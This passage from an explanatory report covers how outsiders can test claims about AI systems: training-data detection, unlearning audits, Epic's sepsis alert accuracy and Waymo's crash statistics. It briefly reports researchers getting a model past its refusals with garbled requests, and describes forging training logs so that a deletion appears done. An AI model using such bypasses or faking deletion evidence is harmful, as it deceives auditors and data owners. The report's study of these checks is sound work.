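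Ranking the codes requires token probabilities. If the firm can see only the model's text output, it could give the model the words before the code and check whether the model completes the number. A model that had never seen the code would do so about once in a million tries. A single appearance has little effect on the model, so the firm could improve its chances of detecting the code by repeating it in many contracts.

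*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a related test that compares a model's probabilities for planted phrases with those for matched control phrases. Its error rate is only as reliable as the matching, so a random draw seems safer. Owners can also watermark their text by slightly favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and a model trained on the text tends to favour the same words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, chance would produce about 9 listed words but the text has 28, which would happen by luck about 7 times in 100 trillion. Such a test can work when only 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) applies watermarking to datasets that companies use for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and its test needs only the model's written answers.

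None of these methods helps an author whose book came out years ago. For that author, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. If a tester tries P prompts and each has U equally plausible continuations, the chance of a false match is at most about P/U. Even if each token had only two plausible options, a 50-token passage would have 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, and the chance of a false match in 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion.

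Some models reproduce far more than that. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it verbatim, and kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8 percent after the researchers got around its safeguards with garbled versions of the request. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 percent. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 percent of a book or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that memorisation also varied widely across 14 open-weight models and 200 books,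 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorising a few books almost entirely. A model's failure to reproduce a book is therefore poor evidence that the company left it out of the training data.

Loose matching can exaggerate the evidence that a model has memorized a text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claimed that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counted matches as short as five words, such as "two cups on the table". The prompts contained detailed summaries of each excerpt, and the models made 100 attempts at each one, producing about 100 times as much text as the book. The paper also had no control, such as a book written after the models' training, to show how many matches would appear by coincidence. Cooper accepts that the paper's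 longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine. The dispute matters outside research because people considering copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing the paper.

### Why parameters cannot prove deletion

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company that trained a model on the data may have to remove the data's effect from the model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data. A variant that takes less computation splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. Other methods adjust the model's existing parameters to approximate the result of retraining.

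*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody can confirm a deletion from a model's parameters alone. For example, a model whose only parameter is the mean of its training data stores 4 when trained on {2, 4, 6}. If the person who contributed the 4 asks for its deletion, retraining on {2, 6} gives 4 again, so the model is the same whether the company honours the request or ignores it.

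A change in the parameter would not prove that the data had been deleted either. A model trained on {2, 4, 9} stores their mean, 5, and deleting the 9 should change this to 3. But {0, 0, 9} also has a mean of 3, so a model that stores 3 might still depend on a 9.

Large networks have the same weakness because each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost exactly the same average. Thudi and colleagues call replacing one batch with another "forging". They proved that forging is possible for the standard training method under realistic assumptions, and they carried it out on standard models and datasets.

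Forging also makes training logs unreliable as proof of deletion. A training log contains saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the data and settings for each step. An inspector repeats a step and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match need not be exact because different chips round numbers differently. To fake a deletion, a company can take its real log and replace every batch that contains the record it claims to have deleted with another batch that has nearly the same average. The edited log passes inspection even though the company never changed the model.

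*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn record has an extremely small chance of working as a forgery, and that the chance shrinks as the inspector's tolerance becomes stricter. A company is therefore very unlikely to produce a forged log by accident. But the result does not rule out records deliberately engineered to work as forgeries, and a company that wants to deceive an inspector has a strong reason to engineer them.

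Testing a model's answers cannot confirm that a text was deleted, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse to repeat it while the text remains in the model's parameters. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If the law firm's planted code stops appearing in the translator's answers, the provider may have deleted it or only suppressed it.

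### Checking the procedure instead

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an inspector has to check how the company carried out the deletion. The inspector needs a procedure that would remove the record's influence and evidence that the company followed it. For retraining, the company would have to commit to the reduced dataset before it starts, so that it cannot change the data later. It would also have to show that it started from fresh parameters, not the old model, and prove that each training step used the committed data. Someone else should control the random order of the data, because one known method of forging depends on the company choosing its own batches.

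*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs to verify that data has been removed from a model, with defences against two published forging methods. Even a perfect proof would cover only the new model, and the company could keep a copy of the old one.

Another approach is to promise something easier to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of unlearning that compare a model with a retrained one "generally not auditable", since an outsider has no retrained model to compare it with. It proposes instead that the model's outputs should be statistically independent of the information the company was asked to remove. An auditor can test this on samples, within the limits of sampling.

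### Why an outsider cannot repeat the training

If a company published everything about a training run, an outsider could in principle repeat it and compare the results. Banaei and colleagues came close to doing this: they had the training data, its order, the settings, and a checkpoint that included the internal state of the training software. Even so, they repeated only the last 50 billion tokens of a run that had already used 4 trillion, and the model had about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K2.

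Developers of the leading commercial models publish none of this. An outsider who collected the data again would also find it changed. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that websites and data suppliers can alter their content without notice, so even the company may be unable to reconstruct a dataset unless it kept a copy.

Retraining on identical data would normally produce different parameters because of rounding and the order of operations. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a hash, the short code that attestation uses to identify a file, therefore cannot show that a stated procedure produced a model. Approximate comparisons are more promising. When Banaei and colleagues compared two of the institute's runs that used the same data in different orders, the differences on unseen text were small compared with the effect of training on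 a document. An inspector able to do a second run might learn a lot from it even if the parameters differed.

### Records that prove how a model was trained

Training logs were originally a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. A thief who has only the finished model would have to invent a plausible training history, which is about as hard as training a model. Logs also let an inspector check a few steps instead of repeating the whole run. But they take up a lot of storage, because the inspector needs a checkpoint next to every step that might be checked, and one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

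Zero-knowledge proofs of training are far from the scale needed for language models such as OLMo 2. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported that a proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and 16 images per batch. The final stage of OLMo 2's training took 23,852 steps, each involving 100 times as many parameters as the classifier and about 2 million tokens. Even at 15 minutes per step, the proofs would take about eight months.

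Each of these records can show that a company used the listed data, but the law firm would still have to find out whether its contracts were on the list, perhaps edited or under another name.

### What has opened the data in practice

Outsiders can inspect a training dataset only if it is public. The Stanford Internet Observatory, for example, found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion samples that developers had used to train image generators.

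Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, providers name large public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most text, and state whether they used data from customers' interactions with their services. The last item is close to what the law firm wants to know. But providers fill in the template themselves, and according to the Act's preamble, regulators should monitor compliance without checking the training data work by work. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before August 2025, so in late 2026 they can still lawfully publish nothing about those models.

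California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general descriptions of the kinds of sources they use. xAI sued the state shortly before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. Neither law lets the firm search the training data for its own contracts.

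Lawsuits have let some outsiders search training data. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the company let the publishers' lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. The publishers told the court in a November 2024 letter that OpenAI's engineers had erased their results from one machine after they had spent more than 150 hours searching. They did not claim this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the publishers could not use it to trace where their articles had gone.

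A company's other records can be better evidence of what it trained on than the model itself. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* found no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of the plaintiffs' books. But documents disclosed in *Bartz* showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025, the *Bartz* judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

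## The stated accuracy of a hospital's sepsis alert

A hospital that buys an AI system to predict sepsis has most of the evidence about whether the system works, unlike the law firm, which can't see its provider's training data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. The hospital has the system's scores and a record of what later happened to each patient, so it could in principle compare the two.

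The best-known system of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's health record software. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems. Every 15 minutes, the model turns information from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. The hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

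Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The model was proprietary, but Epic makes full details of the current version's development available to customers, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). A hospital can check the AUC without those details if it has the scores and a list of the patients who had sepsis.

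### The 2021 test in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the alert's stated accuracy at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and based their definition of sepsis on the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals' care. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalisations. The alert's AUC was 0.63, which they called substantially worse than the developer's figure.

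With the alert set at a score of 6, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations would involve sepsis. At these rates, the model would catch 23 of those cases, miss 47, and wrongly flag about 170 other patients.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold can't catch patients a lower one missed, so the model would still have caught at most 33 percent of cases. The threshold doesn't explain the low AUC either, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

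Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins.

### How two honest figures can differ

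Dutta and colleagues have since measured how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran a newer version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, and compared its scores with three standard definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Cases in 198,494 encounters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on the quality of hospitals' care | 2,366 | 0.94 |
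| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A salesperson could accurately quote an AUC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same scores and patients by using different definitions of sepsis. The definition with the highest AUC also did not give the most reliable alerts. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, about 11 percent of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 7 percent did under SEP-1, which counts fewer cases.

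The timing of the scores can matter even more. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original model used antibiotics as an input. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues in which the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment counted.

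The newer model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions, but the evidence is mixed. In the Mass General Brigham study, its AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers excluded scores produced after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors also use when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

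A tester must also decide what counts as one prediction. In many studies, researchers take the highest score a patient received before sepsis began and check whether it passed the threshold. This gives the model many chances to be right, since a patient who stays for a week gets 672 scores. In other studies, they judge each score separately by whether sepsis followed within a few hours. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, one threshold at Michigan caught 60 percent of patients with sepsis by the first method, and 13 percent of flagged patients had it. By the second method, about one in 69 scores above the same threshold came within four hours of the start of sepsis.

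The mix of patients also changes the results. At Mass General Brigham, 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Low scores for these people can raise a model's AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89, and the lower figure matters more to a hospital that wants alerts for its inpatients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, which found that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

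A sepsis model's alerts are less reliable where sepsis is rare, even if the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well everywhere. For example, if a model flags 60 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it, 31 percent of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 7 percent of patients have sepsis, but only 11 percent are correct where 2 percent do.

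### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted formula, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, while more than 100 still used the original.

Epic's accuracy figures for the new version differ between sources. Wong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites, a range Epic employees gave them in an online meeting. Dutta and colleagues, writing about six weeks later, give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. The difference is small, but a buyer who wanted to hold Epic to its claim would first have to find out which range Epic claims.

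Independent tests have mostly supported the new version. A 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi found that it had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the original, in the emergency department of a hospital serving many poor and uninsured patients. Wong and colleagues then tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They used the Sepsis-3 definition and set each alert to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases so that the systems could be compared.

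| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site and threshold. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems, so Epic's old figure of 0.76 to 0.83 would have been about right for some hospitals and much too high for others.

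Choosing the alert threshold is a practical problem for buyers. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's setting of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Each health system had also trained the model on its own patients, so the results don't directly show how well the model works at a hospital that installs it without local training. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters to train the model locally, far more than a small hospital could collect in a year.

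The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores are unreliable. They then excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases, so the alert caught about 42 percent of all cases (0.6 × 0.7).

None of this shows that the alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model might improve outcomes. It reported 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on the original model. But the study identified patients by billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the recorded death rate even if no more patients survived.

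### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the alert's sensitivity to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If the true sensitivity is p, the number of sepsis cases it needs is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

For p = 0.6, this gives 369 cases. Patients without sepsis don't count towards the total, however many the hospital treats.

Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months under Sepsis-3, or about 111 a year each. One of them would need more than three years to reach 369 cases under that definition, about 11 years under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and about 18 under SEP-1. Epic replaced the original model after four years, so a hospital might finish its test after it has stopped using the version it tested. The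 numbers needed are far larger for failures as rare as fatal car crashes.

A small hospital could still detect a large exaggeration. If the provider promised a sensitivity of 60 percent and the alert caught only 10 of the first 30 cases, chance would produce a result that bad about three times in 1,000. One of the small hospitals would see 30 cases in about three months under Sepsis-3. But if the alert caught 17 of the 30, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent.

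Large hospitals have enough cases, but their records of who had sepsis depend partly on what doctors did. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts only if a doctor ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised or treated doesn't appear as a miss. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which can turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the effect of alerts by hiding the model's scores from staff. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study couldn't do this because they already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care.

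Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues. In that survey, about 61 percent of US hospitals that used predictive models said they had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to have done so. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, and a yes could mean anything from a study like Dutta's to a look at a few dozen charts.

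### The end of the federal disclosure rule

A hospital that can't test a model could at least read how someone else tested it. From January 2025, a US rule required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool supplied with the software, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

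These descriptions could help a hospital interpret the accuracy figure but not verify it, because the developer wrote them. A buyer who knew that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and knew what kinds of hospitals it had tested the model in, would have had good reason to doubt that 0.76 to 0.83 applied to its own wards.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, proposed dropping the requirement after about a year. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members use these tools, asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged.

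ONC abandoned many of its other proposed cuts but kept this one. The final rule was published on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28. It removes all the source attributes for predictive tools, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), much of what the rule removes will likely depend on contracts and market expectations instead. Developers may still have duties under medical device and nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

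A large health system can demand validation results before it signs a contract, and it can test the model itself if it doubts them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and too few patients for a precise test, so it probably loses the most.

### Letting two sellers check each other

In theory, a buyer with very little data could make use of the rivalry between sellers. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a buyer choosing between two models with the help of two powerful advisers, called provers, who have opposing interests. One could work for each seller. The buyer doesn't know which prover to trust, but wants to be fairly sure of choosing a model whose error rate satisfies

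error(chosen model) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(better model).

If the better model is wrong 2 percent of the time and ε is 0.1, the chosen model may be wrong at most 2.2 percent of the time.

In the simplest version, each answer is either right or wrong. Cases where both models give the same answer can't show which is better, so the buyer needs a random sample of the cases where the models disagree. These may be too rare to find by ordinary sampling, so the method includes a way to draw them fairly with the provers' help. The buyer then asks both provers for the correct answers. If the provers contradict each other about a case, the buyer checks that case, finds out which prover gave the false answer, and relies on the other for the rest. The buyer needs only one check, however small the difference between the models.

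The result depends on strong assumptions. At least one prover must be honest, although Canetti and colleagues think the method would often work with two self-interested provers who want opposite outcomes. The buyer must be able to find the correct answer for any case it chooses, and must know how likely each kind of case is. If the buyer can only collect cases as they come, it needs at least 1/η cases to get within η of the better model's error rate, or at least 100 cases for a margin of one percentage point. The provers' computation may also grow exponentially with the size of the input, even if they can see all of both models' parameters.

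The assumptions fit the paper's own example better than they fit a hospital. In that example, a researcher compares two models that predict how proteins interact, and can settle a disputed prediction with an expensive experiment. A hospital can't order an experiment to find out whether a hypothetical patient would develop sepsis, and for real patients the answer depends on the definition of sepsis. Two sellers might both prefer the definition that gives the higher AUC, and then neither would have a reason to object to it. The method also finds only the better of two models, and both could miss most patients with sepsis.

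## The claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars and claims that these cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. A large hospital treats enough sepsis cases to test its sepsis alert within months, but a passenger has no comparable way to test Waymo's claim. By the company's own figures, one of its cars is in a crash that injures someone about once every 1.5 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts a lifetime of human driving at about 850,000 miles. The evidence therefore has to come from whole fleets, and even a large fleet may not have driven far enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

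### The 3/n rule

The rule that gave the law firm its limit of 3 in 1,000, after 1,000 documents without a failure, also works for miles. If every mile carries the same small chance p of a death, the 95 percent limit on p after n miles without one comes from the same equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet had 55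 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies along the way. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 578 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet has to drive until about 96 people have died, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this size from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a criterion for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

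Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers' crashes cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths, test drives alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough before companies sold rides in them.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

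| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its own intervals in charts. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exactly known. Seven of the injury crashes involved pedestrians, where 93 were expected, and nine involved cyclists, where 65 were expected.

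Chance can't explain differences this large. The advantage would disappear only if human drivers' injury rate were less than a fifth of what Waymo estimates. That estimate is therefore the natural place to look for a mistake.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because federal researchers estimate that people never report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own.

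The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that they belong there because they are part of the traffic its cars replace. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The available figures suggest that this comparison would shrink the cars' advantage without removing it. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. Removing all those crashes from the human record would lower the fatal crash rate by only about half.

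Some critics object that the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking, because ordinary traffic includes many old cars, Infobae reports. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one in front. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes, including those where another driver hit the Waymo, were only 48 percent below the benchmark, while its crashes at intersections were 96 percent below. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars seems to matter little. However, Waymo took part in that study, and its researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the benchmark.

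### What independent researchers could reproduce

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the federal government. They removed duplicates from 1,692 records covering 2021 to 2024, which left 977 incidents. Then they read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This gave them crashes they could compare with those in police records without estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

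Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, it was 81 percent lower. The results for individual cities and crash types were much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69.

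According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo said the IIHS study confirmed its earlier finding of 79 percent fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The study does support Waymo's analysis, but it covers mostly the same miles and relies on mileage figures and crash reports from Waymo.

The two sets of human injury rates also differ, and in one city the difference is large. All the figures below give the number of vehicles in injury crashes per million miles.

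| Area | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Human rate, IIHS | Waymo's cars to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 0.52 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the gap. In San Francisco, its benchmark is still more than three times as high after accounting for that correction, probably because Waymo weights the human rate towards the crowded streets where its cars spend most of their time, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, and the company publishes human crashes and miles for small squares of the map so that others can repeat it. In the spring of 2026, though, the published data ended at March 2025, a year before the results they were meant to explain.

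Even with the lower IIHS rates, Waymo's cars would have about half the human injury rate or less in all four areas. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because it counts minor injuries in Waymo crashes that human drivers would not have reported. The claim about injuries is therefore well supported, but the exact figure of 82 percent depends on Waymo's adjustments.

Part of the advantage comes from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This effect seems small, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction for crashes in which an airbag deployed is also 82 percent. The comparison is also limited to city streets in places with hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance.

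### What the mileage supports for deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. None occurred in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rode into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him.

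Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on their rate at about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice RAND's figure of 1.09. RAND's figure counts each death once, even if several vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the two are not quite comparable. By the same count as Waymo's, human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's limit is slightly above this rate too, and any fatal crash in 2026 would push it higher.

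If both crashes were left out because other people seem to have caused them, the human figure would also have to leave out drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. There is no agreed way to do this from police records.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately. It points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Together with the large drop in serious injuries, this makes a lower death rate likely. But the inference assumes that Waymo's crashes turn fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes do. A rare software fault that nearly always killed someone could make that assumption false while barely changing the injury figures.

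### Why a software update weakens the evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same for every mile, but companies keep changing the software that drives the car. Suppose a fleet covers 225 million miles with one version and 50 million with a new one, all without a death. The total is the 275 million miles that RAND asked for, but the new version's own record only supports an upper bound of 3 deaths per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million, more than five times the human rate. The older miles help only if there is some reason to believe the update did not make the car more dangerous.

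Waymo combines the results from all its software versions. It argues that dividing the miles by version would reduce statistical power, that studies of other car safety systems also combine versions, and that recent miles count for more anyway because the fleet has grown so fast.

For injuries, an outsider can partly get around this by comparing successive editions of Waymo's figures. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, its cars drove 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 for the period up to the end of March. The cumulative count of crashes with serious injuries stayed at three, so no new ones were recorded in those three months. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious crashes in that period was below about 0.06 per million miles, against a human rate of 0.21. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained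 the police report, so the count could still rise. One quarter of data is therefore enough to show whether recent software has become much worse at avoiding injuries.

The same approach fails for deaths. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would have to run one version of its software for some 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. It is unlikely to go that long without changing the software.

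### The federal crash reports

Outsiders can study Waymo's crashes because a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies that operate automated vehicles to report their crashes. NHTSA publishes details such as the location, the car's speed, the worst injury and a written account of what happened.

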